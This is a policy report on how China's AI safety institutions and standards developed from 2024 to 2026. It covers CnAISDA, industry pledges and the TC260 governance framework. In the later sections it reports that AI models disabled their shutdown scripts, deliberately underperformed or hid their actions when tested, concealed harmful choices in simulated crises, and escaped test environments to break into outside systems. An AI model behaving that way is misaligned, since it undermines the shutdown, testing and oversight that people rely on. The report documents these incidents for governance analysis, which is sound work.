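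The official translation uses the softer word "oversight", which may mean only monitoring, while "regulation" implies rules that companies must obey. Both versions translate *anquan* as "safety", although the Party's translators had used "security" in some earlier documents, a change Concordia AI noted. The new wording shows how the Party wanted foreigners to read the clause, but Chinese officials had only the original, in which *anquan* can mean either.

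The clause's position in the document is better evidence of its meaning. It appears in the national security section, in a subsection on public security that also covers disaster prevention and relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological dangers. Sheehan concludes that the leadership had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to epidemics or industrial disasters. He is confident that it did not mean chatbot output, because the decision covers generative AI content elsewhere. That makes the clause different from nearly every binding AI rule China had issued. However, the clause directly follows a phrase about strengthening cybersecurity, so an official could also read it as a call to protect AI systems from hackers.

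Official commentaries did not settle the matter:

- An explainer published with the decision mentioned risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", with no explicit reference to frontier risk.
- A study guide for Party members insisted that development must not come at the expense of safety and called for preventive action. Xi was one of its four editors.
- An article in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, came closest to the scientists' concerns. It called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for general-purpose large models that are safe and controllable. Its writer was a senior official in Jiangsu province, not a national leader.

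That October, Singer wrote that the plenum had underscored the need for a regulatory body focused on AI safety. This goes beyond the text. Neither translation mentions a new body, and a "system" can consist of procedures that existing ministries carry out. In 2025, Singer and two colleagues wrote more cautiously that the decision did not state the risks and did not necessarily mean that China planned an institute, though some people took it as a sign that the leadership might consider frontier safety a priority.

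Their later reading fits what followed. In the same month, an official of the national legislature indicated that China would legislate on AI gradually and rely on existing rules where possible. Developers registered 238 generative AI services with the government during 2024, after reviews that still tested mainly for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. TC260 did discuss loss of control in the voluntary framework it published in September. The plenum had given officials an instruction from the party leadership but had not said which ministry should carry it out, which encouraged several groups to offer their services.

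### The Venice statement

The scientists held their third meeting in Venice from 5 to 8 September to work out how states could enforce the Beijing red lines, as *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) explains. The title of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) shares its central phrase with the report that Xue's group had released in Shanghai two months earlier. Xue and two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed the statement. Chinese experts had until then mostly adapted foreign ideas about AI safety, but this idea may well have spread from China.

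The signatories wanted each state to have an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would meet in an international body and agree on how to register models, report incidents and prepare for emergencies. The signatories also wanted states to treat safety as an area of scientific cooperation, separate from their competition to build the most capable AI.

The signatories also set out how a developer should prove that a system is safe. Governments would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. Limited testing would be enough for a model below a threshold, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Regulators could require independent experts to approve the safety case before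 the developer trained the model further or released it. The signatories wanted more than tests because tests give only a rough picture of a model. They also asked for monitoring after release, when a system may interact with other AI systems and behave in ways nobody predicted.

Finally, the scientists asked for research into verification, meaning ways to check what a developer or another country says about its AI without exposing its secrets. Auditors or mechanisms built into AI chips might do this. Before the Bletchley summit, Liz Truss had objected that nobody could expect China to keep its word. Verification would partly answer that objection, because states that can check each other's behaviour need less trust. The methods were not ready, so the scientists wanted governments and philanthropists to fund work on them.

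In Shanghai in July 2025, the group focused on deception by AI systems and called for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that countries could verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start. In London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University, the group urged states to act together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some state-level cyberattack capabilities.

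### Beijing and Shanghai compete

The Venice signatories praised the new AI safety institutes and asked states to fund them properly. China still had no national institute, but by September several organisations seemed to want that role.

| Body | First public sign | People and institutions behind it | Activity by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI Safety Network | June 2024 | Zeng Yi | A website in English only, with links to its members' existing work |
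| Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory | July 2024, at the close of WAIC | A centre of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and an information security testing centre, with support from two city departments | No public news after the launch |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | September 2024 | Several Beijing bodies, with Zeng as director | Hosted a meeting with Britain's institute in October |
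| China AI Development and Safety Research Network | September 2024, on a slide in Zeng's speech at the United Nations | Not public | None known |

Zeng was connected with three of the four. When he announced the Chinese AI Safety Network, he called it "complementary" to the foreign institutes. Elmgren and Guest doubted that it was a real centre of activity because it had no website in Chinese, which a body coordinating Chinese researchers would presumably have. The Beijing institute had more substance and was working on a system for assessing AI ethics and safety. Its English website shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI", a clear sign that it aspired to the same role as the foreign institutes.

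The network on Zeng's slide turned out to matter most, because its name directly translates the Chinese name that CnAISDA adopted when it appeared in 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* describes a separate website, first archived in September 2024, with the same Chinese name and a slightly different English one. Rumours of an official announcement circulated for the rest of the year, but none came.

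Ministries had good reasons to object to the choice of a single candidate. An institute that tested frontier models for the state would gain influence over companies and speak for China abroad, and each candidate had its own patrons. CAICT belongs to MIIT, MOST and the Beijing city government fund BAAI, and Shanghai officials had backed their city's laboratory. The CAC already reviewed chatbots before release and could keep a model off the market, so a new testing body might have taken over part of its work. Sheehan noted that several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI governance and that a new institution would need agreement among them.

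The leadership had less reason to care which city won, but choosing one would still have had drawbacks. Singer and colleagues argue that the Party gains flexibility by not picking a domestic champion. It could draw on every group's experts and decide later how strictly to test Chinese models, if at all. This explanation is persuasive because no emergency forced a decision. Existing bodies could already do much of the technical work, and a strong national tester might have hindered companies trying to catch up with the United States.

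Foreign policy gave Beijing further reasons to hesitate. Elmgren and Guest suggest that China, which wants to lead in global AI governance, was reluctant to copy a British and American model. Beijing also risked embarrassment if it founded an institute to join the others and was then left out. Chinese officials had attended the Seoul summit in May but did not sign its statement on building an international network of institutes.

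That network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, without China. DigiChina concludes that China's lack of an institute was at least part of the reason. It cannot have been the whole reason, because Kenya and Australia were invited and neither had an institute at the time. Without an institute, China's experts had no official body through which to ask to join, though having one would not have guaranteed China's admission.

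## The launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris, February 2025

Less than three months after the San Francisco meeting, China had a body that could represent it at such gatherings. By 6 February 2025, DigiChina had found an English-language website for the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The site listed eight institutions and ten experts but no director, and many of its links did not work. The group appeared as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute" on the official list of events around the Paris AI Action Summit, the successor to the summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul.

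### Two announcements in Paris

Fu Ying spoke about the new body on 10 February, at a forum held alongside the summit by the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank. Asked why China had no AI safety institute, she replied that it had set up an equivalent network with government support. She also recalled a 2019 discussion in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (Center for International Security and Strategy, Tsinghua University, 2025), she had told them that people could keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together, but that machines would be more likely to gain the upper hand if the two countries used advanced AI against each other.

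The formal launch took place the next day. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao leads, organised it with Xue Lan's governance institute at Tsinghua. More than 60 experts took part and over 140,000 people watched online, according to the organisers' report, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, 2025). Xue, who chaired the event, said the association would help carry out Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and speak for China in dialogue with foreign safety institutes.

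One of the foreign speakers was Max Tegmark, whose remarks in Beijing the previous June had prompted Chinese panellists to say they would welcome an institute. He wanted powerful AI systems to meet safety standards before release, as medicines and nuclear plants do. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued that countries could deal with deepfakes and misinformation largely at home, but that preventing loss of control depended on coordination among the few countries with the most advanced technology. He thought the UN's role in such problems was limited, which was awkward for the Chinese government because it prefers to work through the UN.

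The Chinese speakers gave more attention to development:

- Yao praised DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and powerful R1 model had shaken financial markets in January, and described the growth of safety research in China.
- Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, set out five levels of progress towards AGI and placed current models between the second (alignment and reasoning) and the third (self-learning).
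- Hu Guodong, who directs an MIIT laboratory for AI applications and testing, talked about AI in farming, industry, shopping and medicine.
- Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua, said that safety should help innovation and should not become an excuse for sacrificing development.

The organisers' summary of Yao's speech includes nothing as stark as his warning in Shanghai seven months earlier, though it may have left out his strongest remarks.

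The summit as a whole had also moved away from extreme risks. JD Vance, the American vice president, told attendees that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as Xi's special representative, who was much more senior than the vice minister it had sent to Bletchley Park. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), China joined more than 60 signatories of a final statement mainly about the benefits of AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign.

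### Red lines and early warning

At the launch, CnAISDA shared a document with six proposals for international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese. In summary, the founders asked for:

1. A global framework with the UN as the main forum and the safety institutes as partners in discussing common risks. It should let the world keep track of the most advanced systems and "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models".
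2. Joint action against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups.
3. Scientific agreement on risks and red lines, early warning about AI systems that could cause catastrophe or threaten human existence, and more investment in safety research.
4. Shared information on safety standards, regulation and research among companies, scientists and governments.
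5. International research networks, and expert panels to identify and assess risks.
6. Help for countries with less advanced AI, including infrastructure and platforms for safety testing.

The document joins two lines of thought that had been mostly separate in 2023. The UN's central role, the list of criminal users and the help for poorer countries follow Xi's Initiative. Red lines and early warning come from the scientists' dialogues in Beijing and Venice, where Yao and Xue had signed the statements. However, the founders left out the scientists' most demanding measures. The six proposals don't require companies to register models, prove them safe or shut them down, and the call for more safety spending has no figure.

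The third proposal is also firmer in English than in Chinese. The English version asks countries to "set early warning thresholds" for the most dangerous systems, as the scientists had asked in Venice. The Chinese version asks only for early warning (*yujing*, 预警) about such systems and does not mention thresholds. An official could therefore support it as a general duty to watch for danger without agreeing to any test. The difference may come from loose translation. Both versions include the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks", which Xi's Initiative did not.

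### Eight institutions and one puzzle

All the founding members were existing organizations. Elmgren and Guest's 2024 study had already described most of them, according to the study's IAPS web page, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. Concordia AI sorts the members into universities and research institutes, state-backed laboratories, and think tanks with government ties.

| Member | Type | What it contributes |
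|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Contact address; the expertise and connections of Yao and Xue; policy and technical research |
| Peking University | University | Research on alignment, including the work of PAIR Lab |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research institute | Zeng Yi's work on AI ethics and governance |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | State-backed laboratory | Model testing and meetings with foreign scientists |
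| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Technical safety research and tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | State-backed laboratory | Research under Yao's leadership; helped to organise the launch |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under MIIT | Tests of companies' models, advice on policy and work on standards |
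| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Think tank under MIIT | Unclear; perhaps administrative support or a voice for industry |

Some members were researching the kind of danger named in the third proposal. In March 2025 researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute published *Nuclear Deployed*, a study of how AI agents make decisions in simulated crises such as wars and pandemics. They ran 14,400 simulations with 12 leading models. Many models chose harmful actions without being told to, then tried to hide them. Models with stronger reasoning were often more dangerous. The simulations cannot show how often this would happen in real use, but they support the scientists' decision in Beijing to make deception one of their red lines.

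CnAISDA did not include the safety institute that Zeng directed in Beijing or the safety laboratory that Shanghai had launched in July 2024, though both had looked like candidates in that year's competition to become China's AI safety institute. Zeng's academy and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were members, so the people behind the rival plans were still represented.

Unlike the others, CCID had little to do with AI safety, though it had taken part in some unofficial international talks on the digital economy. It does research and provides technical services for the government, and it also does work for the military industry. It is the lead coordinator of more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association.

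Singer and colleagues offer two explanations for CCID's involvement. CCID might give CnAISDA administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or it might represent the development side and balance the members most worried about safety. The second seems somewhat more likely. There is little sign that CCID does the administrative work, since Tsinghua supplied the association's contact details and helped to organise the launch. MIIT also had CAICT in the group to provide technical knowledge of AI, and would hardly have needed CCID for that.

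### A voice abroad without a laboratory

China gave existing institutions a shared name and a place to meet foreigners, whereas Britain created its institute as a new part of government. The comparison below uses figures that Singer and colleagues gave in June 2025.

| | British institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New government organisation | Coalition of eight existing institutions |
| Annual budget | £50 million (about $68 million) | No separate budget apparent |
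| Staff | More than 100 full-time | No dedicated staff apparent |
| Testing | Tests frontier models, for example for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Leaves testing to its members |
| Research | Has its own programme, including work on safety cases | No research teams of its own apparent |
| Work abroad | One function among several | Main function |

The table understates China's capacity because CnAISDA's members have their own staff and money. CAICT, for example, runs its own safety and security assessments, which ChinAI covers. But CnAISDA does not decide what CAICT tests. Britain's institute can direct its own staff to study a new danger, while CnAISDA would have to persuade one of its members to do so.

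Fu told the Paris forum that China had chosen a network so that everyone could participate and share information. Ministries, institutes and companies were already working on AI safety, so a single new institute would have represented only part of the field. The network also suited the government, which gained a representative abroad without placing new demands on Chinese developers.

Canada, France and India had also built coalitions, dividing the work of a safety institute among existing organisations. France and India announced their bodies in January 2025, shortly before CnAISDA's launch, and neither announcement mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to keep under control. CnAISDA was organised like the newer institutes but, on paper, shared the concern with catastrophe that had motivated the first ones.

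Some Chinese and foreign observers had hoped for more after the Third Plenum called for an AI safety "supervision and regulation system". Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* said CnAISDA was unlikely to take on the role of the American and British institutes in the short term. *Is China Serious About AI Safety*, published in AI Frontiers that October by the three researchers behind the June study, described CnAISDA as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system."

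### The order of the words

The association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development, omits "research", and replaces "network" (网络, *wangluo*) with "association".

Singer and colleagues think each word order suits a different audience. Foreign safety institutes would expect safety to come first, while Chinese officials are used to the pairing of development and safety/security in Party documents and in the CAC's generative AI rules. The introduction to the six proposals follows the same pattern, with the English version referring to cooperation on "AI safety and governance" and the Chinese to cooperation on AI development and safety governance.

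The order of "Development" and "Safety" in the Chinese name stayed the same, which makes it good evidence of domestic priorities. The founders were less consistent in English, so the order there is weaker evidence of a deliberate message to foreigners. Xue's institute put "Development" first in the headline of its report on the launch and "Safety" first at the end. Fu also called the body a "network" in English.

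The group may have called itself an "association" rather than a "network" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which foreign governments had already formed. In the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu says it avoided the word "institute" because there were already plenty of institutes and "network" emphasised collaboration.

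### Fu and Bengio on open models

The clash in the BBC's headline was mainly about open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). People often call these models open source, although many developers keep their training data private.

Fu shared the stage on 10 February with Yoshua Bengio, who had led the first full International AI Safety Report. She thanked him for the report, which ran to about 400 pages in Chinese translation, and said she had not finished it. Fu argued that openness was the most effective way to prevent AI from causing harm, because outsiders who could see how a model worked had "better opportunities to detect and solve problems". She found the secrecy of the large American companies more worrying.

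Bengio objected that criminals could misuse open models, but conceded that it was easier to find safety problems in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT, which is closed. In an article after the summit, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) accepted that openness carried risks but maintained that in practice people would discover weaknesses sooner with open models and improve the technology quickly.

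Both had a point, because finding a flaw and preventing misuse are different problems. Independent researchers can test an open model thoroughly without its maker's permission. But a repair does not reach copies people have already downloaded, and users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. Fu's argument is therefore strongest for accidental faults in models of limited ability, and much weaker for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, since a single unrepaired copy might be enough. The same difficulty applies to CnAISDA's own first proposal, to "curb the proliferation" of dangerous models.

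The question mattered to Chinese developers because so many of them had released their models openly. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a wide range of Chinese companies and institutions that release efficient models for others to adapt. They were trying several ways to earn money from open models, but it was uncertain which would last. The state also benefited. Open release put Chinese technology into products around the world, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* notes. Limits on open release would have hurt both the companies' business and China's claim to share AI with poorer countries.

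In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model. When Fu and Bengio spoke, people could still argue that the most dangerous abilities would appear first in closed American models. That argument became harder to make once an open Chinese model led in a field such as coding.

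Beijing allowed the release of Kimi K3, so it evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable, but it may become more selective. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, China may adopt a graded system to balance the gains against the security risks. Such a system could leave most models open and restrict only the most dangerous, which would address part of Bengio's objection while keeping the strategy Fu defended.

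### Who stands behind the association

Xue's institute and Fu said in February 2025 that the government supported CnAISDA, but no official publicly confirmed this at the time. State media covered the launch extensively, which would have been unlikely if the authorities had disapproved. Several members belong to ministries or receive state money, and all are subject to state supervision. This evidence does not show that the association was a government office, or which part of the state had approved it.

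In June, Singer and colleagues suggested that the sponsor might be the NDRC, the economic planning ministry. A month later, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the NDRC, said in Shanghai that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls this the first public confirmation by an official. Huo's remark fits their suggestion, but he didn't name the sponsor.

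Government support allowed CnAISDA's experts to present themselves abroad as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, but it gave them no visible power to see a company's unreleased models or delay a release. The NDRC could still be a useful patron because, in Sheehan's view, it might lead China's side in AI talks with the United States. But its main job is economic planning, so its backing is not evidence that the leadership wanted strict controls on developers.

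### From Paris to Shanghai

CnAISDA's first major public activity after the launch was a three-hour plenary at WAIC in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. No previous main forum or plenary at WAIC had focused explicitly on safety. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio spoke alongside Yao, Xue and the heads of CAICT and CCID. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His warning was significant because CAICT has a role in testing models. CnAISDA also hosted the presentation of an updated version of the safety pledge that Chinese companies had made in December 2024.

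The plenary showed that CnAISDA could bring officials, companies and leading foreign scientists together at home as well as abroad. Panels that summer covered technical verification and the risks of many AI agents acting together, which were new to much of the audience, according to AI Frontiers. Yet that October the association still had no dedicated staff or budget. It also had no Chinese-language website, which made it more accessible to foreign officials than to most Chinese engineers.

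Working closely with Americans became harder in March 2025, when the US government put BAAI on its Entity List of organisations it considers a security concern. Organisations under US jurisdiction may not sell or transfer technology to BAAI. The listing does not forbid conversation, but it is unclear when discussing a safety test becomes transferring technology, so cautious American institutions may avoid BAAI altogether. CCID's military work could cause similar worries, though the listing did not cover CCID.

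American politics also made cooperation harder. Members of Congress had proposed restrictions on AI research with China, and officials feared that technical cooperation on safety might also improve Chinese military systems. The United States had promised $11 million to the international network of safety institutes, but $3.8 million of that was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration had largely dismantled. Fu had expected little from cooperation between the two governments. Zhao, in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, quotes her as saying in Paris that "many are not optimistic".

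China had more opportunities to cooperate with other countries. Singapore had worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and Britain's institute had contacted Chinese organisations before CnAISDA existed. These contacts show that foreign governments were willing to work with some of the association's members, but they were with individual institutions and are not evidence of joint tests with CnAISDA.

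On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door dialogue at WAIC on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including delegates from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. Yao named three main dangers: misuse, loss of control over systems that work for long periods, and "cognitive erosion", presumably a decline in people's ability to think. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, also reports a discussion of whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards. If they did, developers might not have to repeat the same test in every market.

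By then the association described its work more broadly, with plans to "advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation" and promote safety standards as well as represent China abroad. Its eight founding institutions were the same as in Paris, and the technical work at the dialogue still came from its members. Yao presented a Tsinghua team's automated tests of frontier models, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an AI safety programme is. That summer, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* listed CnAISDA among the bodies with a stake in frontier safety, but did not credit it with closing Beijing's gap between expertise and authority.

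## How frontier risk entered Chinese standards and company practice, December 2024 to 2026

CnAISDA had no power over companies, so Chinese developers made their promises about dangerous models elsewhere. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. The Chinese start-ups 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies endorsed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments.

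### The Seoul promises in Chinese form

The domestic pledge came from the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), which works closely with CAICT. All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul text endorsed it, along with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, which had not signed in Seoul. Concordia AI called the pledge the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken. The table compares the two texts, using Concordia AI's summary of the Chinese one.

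| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Identify and reduce risks throughout development | Kept |
| Staff | Assign responsibilities and enough resources | Fund dedicated safety teams | Kept, more specific |
| Testing | Red-team for severe and novel threats | Test rigorously, for instance by red-teaming | Kept, without the stress on severe threats |
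| Openness | Publish a safety framework and report on its use | Increase transparency and allow outside oversight | Kept, less specific |
| Protecting systems | Guard unreleased model weights | Secure data, software and hardware | Broadened |
| Research | Keep improving methods for assessing and reducing risk | Study frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots | Kept, with agents and robots added |
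| Thresholds | Define levels of risk that would be intolerable | Not among the six points | Dropped |
| Stopping | Do not develop or release a model if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | Not among the six points | Dropped |

The last two rows matter most. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, describes how thresholds work in leading developers' policies. A company tries to find the full extent of a model's capabilities, usually before release but also during training and afterwards. If its safeguards cannot manage the risks it finds, it must halt development or deployment. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that gives an amateur substantial help with a pathogen. Under the Chinese pledge, a company could run the same test, get an alarming result and still release the model without violating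 the pledge.

CAICT asked the signatories to send details of their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. It cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both of which are built around thresholds, so the drafters probably knew they were leaving out a stopping rule. Without one, the pledge was easier for seventeen competitors to accept, and it suited a government that wanted them to catch up with American companies. Many signatories may also have lacked the tests needed to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

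In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Singer saw an opportunity for Chinese and American companies to agree on safety measures. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes Singer on a "surprising consensus" between developers in the two countries, but objects that the Party's political goals constrain what Chinese companies and scientists can do. The two texts support Singer on procedures such as testing and staffing, but show much less agreement on when a company should stop.

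The stricter promise also had little visible effect on its Chinese signatories. Companies that signed in Seoul were supposed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, but Zhipu did not. Worldwide, at least 12 companies had such frameworks by late 2025, more than double the number a year earlier, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). CAICT did follow up on the weaker domestic pledge, and in July 2025 DeepSeek and other signatories disclosed how they had carried it out. In February 2026, 13 companies signed another AIIA pledge, on agent safety.

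### Monitoring, warning and emergency response

China's leaders were also giving AI risk more attention in early 2025. At Davos in January, Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a term for a likely danger that people neglect. He compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver cannot confidently accelerate. Concordia AI noted that top officials rarely say "gray rhino", and that their use of the term in finance had tended to precede concrete government action.

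On 25 February the government replaced its national emergency plan, which dated from 2005. The new plan lists AI safety among the risks that officials should monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo held a study session on public safety, where it grouped AI with disaster prevention and food and drug safety, much as the Third Plenum had.

The Politburo devoted a session to AI on 25 April 2025, its first since Gao Wen led one in 2018. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks and challenges. He wanted faster work on laws, policies and ethical rules, as well as systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. He also spent much of the session on self-reliance, calling for China to master advanced chips and basic software and to apply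 AI widely in industry.

The words about monitoring, warning and response do not show that Xi had loss of control in mind, since they fit an outbreak of malicious software as well as a system that resists control. But they did give officials monitoring, warning and response systems to build. On 22 September TC260 issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes them as a way to classify and grade incidents, but they do not explicitly address frontier risk. By early 2026 state media were using the phrase "loss of control" after another leadership study session, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*.

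### Three versions of the TC260 framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the best record of how the official description of frontier risk changed, because the committee has published a new version every September since 2024.

| Version | Frontier risks | Main remedies | Drafters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Help with weapons and cyberattacks; a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with people for control | Alignment with human values, human control, emergency response | TC260, under the CAC's guidance |
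| 2.0 (2025) | As before, plus a sudden leap in intelligence and criminal misuse of open models | Emergency "circuit breakers", human final decisions, exclusion of weapons data from training, graded risk levels | TC260 and CNCERT, with laboratories, universities and companies |
| 3.0 (2026) | As before, plus deception of testers, refusal to shut down, self-improvement and cyberattacks that an AI starts itself | Separate guidance for agents, supervised trials, company tests with outside checks | TC260, with CAC bodies, research institutes and companies |

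The first version of the framework described loss of control as a possibility for the distant future. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI developing self-awareness and seeking power. Researchers at several state institutions then explained the framework in a cybersecurity journal. Experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, described catastrophic AI risks as "unknown unknowns" and cited Geoffrey Hinton and the scientists' Venice dialogue. The citation is good evidence that some specialists who advise on Chinese standards read material from the dialogues.

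In the second version, TC260 added the risk of an abrupt jump in ability and made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" a governing principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025) wrote in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that this version contains perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that models learn knowledge useful for weapons. TC260 worried that terrorists could use AI to retrieve such knowledge, and wanted developers to keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training. It also wanted people to make the final decision at critical stages and operators to have a "one-click" way to stop a system in an extreme situation.

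This version also contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open models. The drafters wrote that open models could pass their defects on to every product built from them and make it easier for criminals to train malicious versions. They proposed only stronger assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, and its account of loss of control now includes reported incidents as well as future risks. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled their shutdown scripts, and of others that noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. In one reported case, a model broke out of its test environment and entered real outside systems to raise its score. This probably refers to July 2026, when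 OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Chinese models had behaved similarly. In August, Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

TC260 accepts that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a system and to trust the results of safety tests. This weakens the second version's main remedy, because a one-click switch is of little use against a system that can disable it. The committee also writes in the preface that models already show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the technology will exceed human foresight and control. Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun had warned of recursive self-improvement in 2021, five years before it appeared in a document written under the CAC's guidance.

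Domestic priorities are just as visible in the third version. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" in the same paragraph where it asks for research into common rules for catastrophic risk. It treats foreign export controls as a safety/security risk because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. It criticizes both open and closed models, because users can strip an open model's safeguards and its makers cannot repair every copy, while outsiders cannot easily audit a closed model's safeguards.

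The list of drafters also shows whose concerns went into the framework. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, names as drafters the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the CAC, the regulator responsible for online content. The acknowledgements in the second version include Alibaba, Huawei, and leading laboratories and universities. Scientists and companies therefore had a way to put frontier risk into the text, but the CAC guided the work.

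### Guidance without legal force

None of the three versions is binding, because TC260 is a standards committee and cannot create legal duties by publishing a framework. Sheehan and Singer compare the text to the American standards agency's voluntary AI risk management framework, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster. TC260 issued a draft plan for 24 standards four months after the first version, and several standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025.

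The arrangement suits the CAC. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC became cautious about new binding law after its generative AI rules and now maintains its influence through TC260's yearly updates. As a standards committee, TC260 can revise a list of risks every year without reopening disputes between ministries, and companies face no penalty for not following it. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, nevertheless expects regulators to use the third version as a benchmark (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026).

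Risk grading is the part of TC260's framework most likely to become mandatory. In the second version, TC260 asked regulators to grade AI systems by their level of intelligence, use and scale. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. Ten days after releasing the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard. If ministries adopted the standard, they could apply strict requirements only to systems at the top levels. The July 2023 rules had promised this approach but had not defined any grades.

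Testing is further behind. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by China's state radio website 央广网, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three layers of checks: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, says in the same report that China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Without regular guardrail tests, regulators can hardly verify a company's claim that its model would refuse to help with a weapon.

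### Zhou Bowen's working group

On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up a working group for AI safety, known as WG9, under Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Until then, a group that also dealt with quantum computing and other new technologies had handled AI safety. At WG9's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results. Concordia AI later joined, so the national standards group now included two members of the community that had spent years discussing loss of control at conferences.

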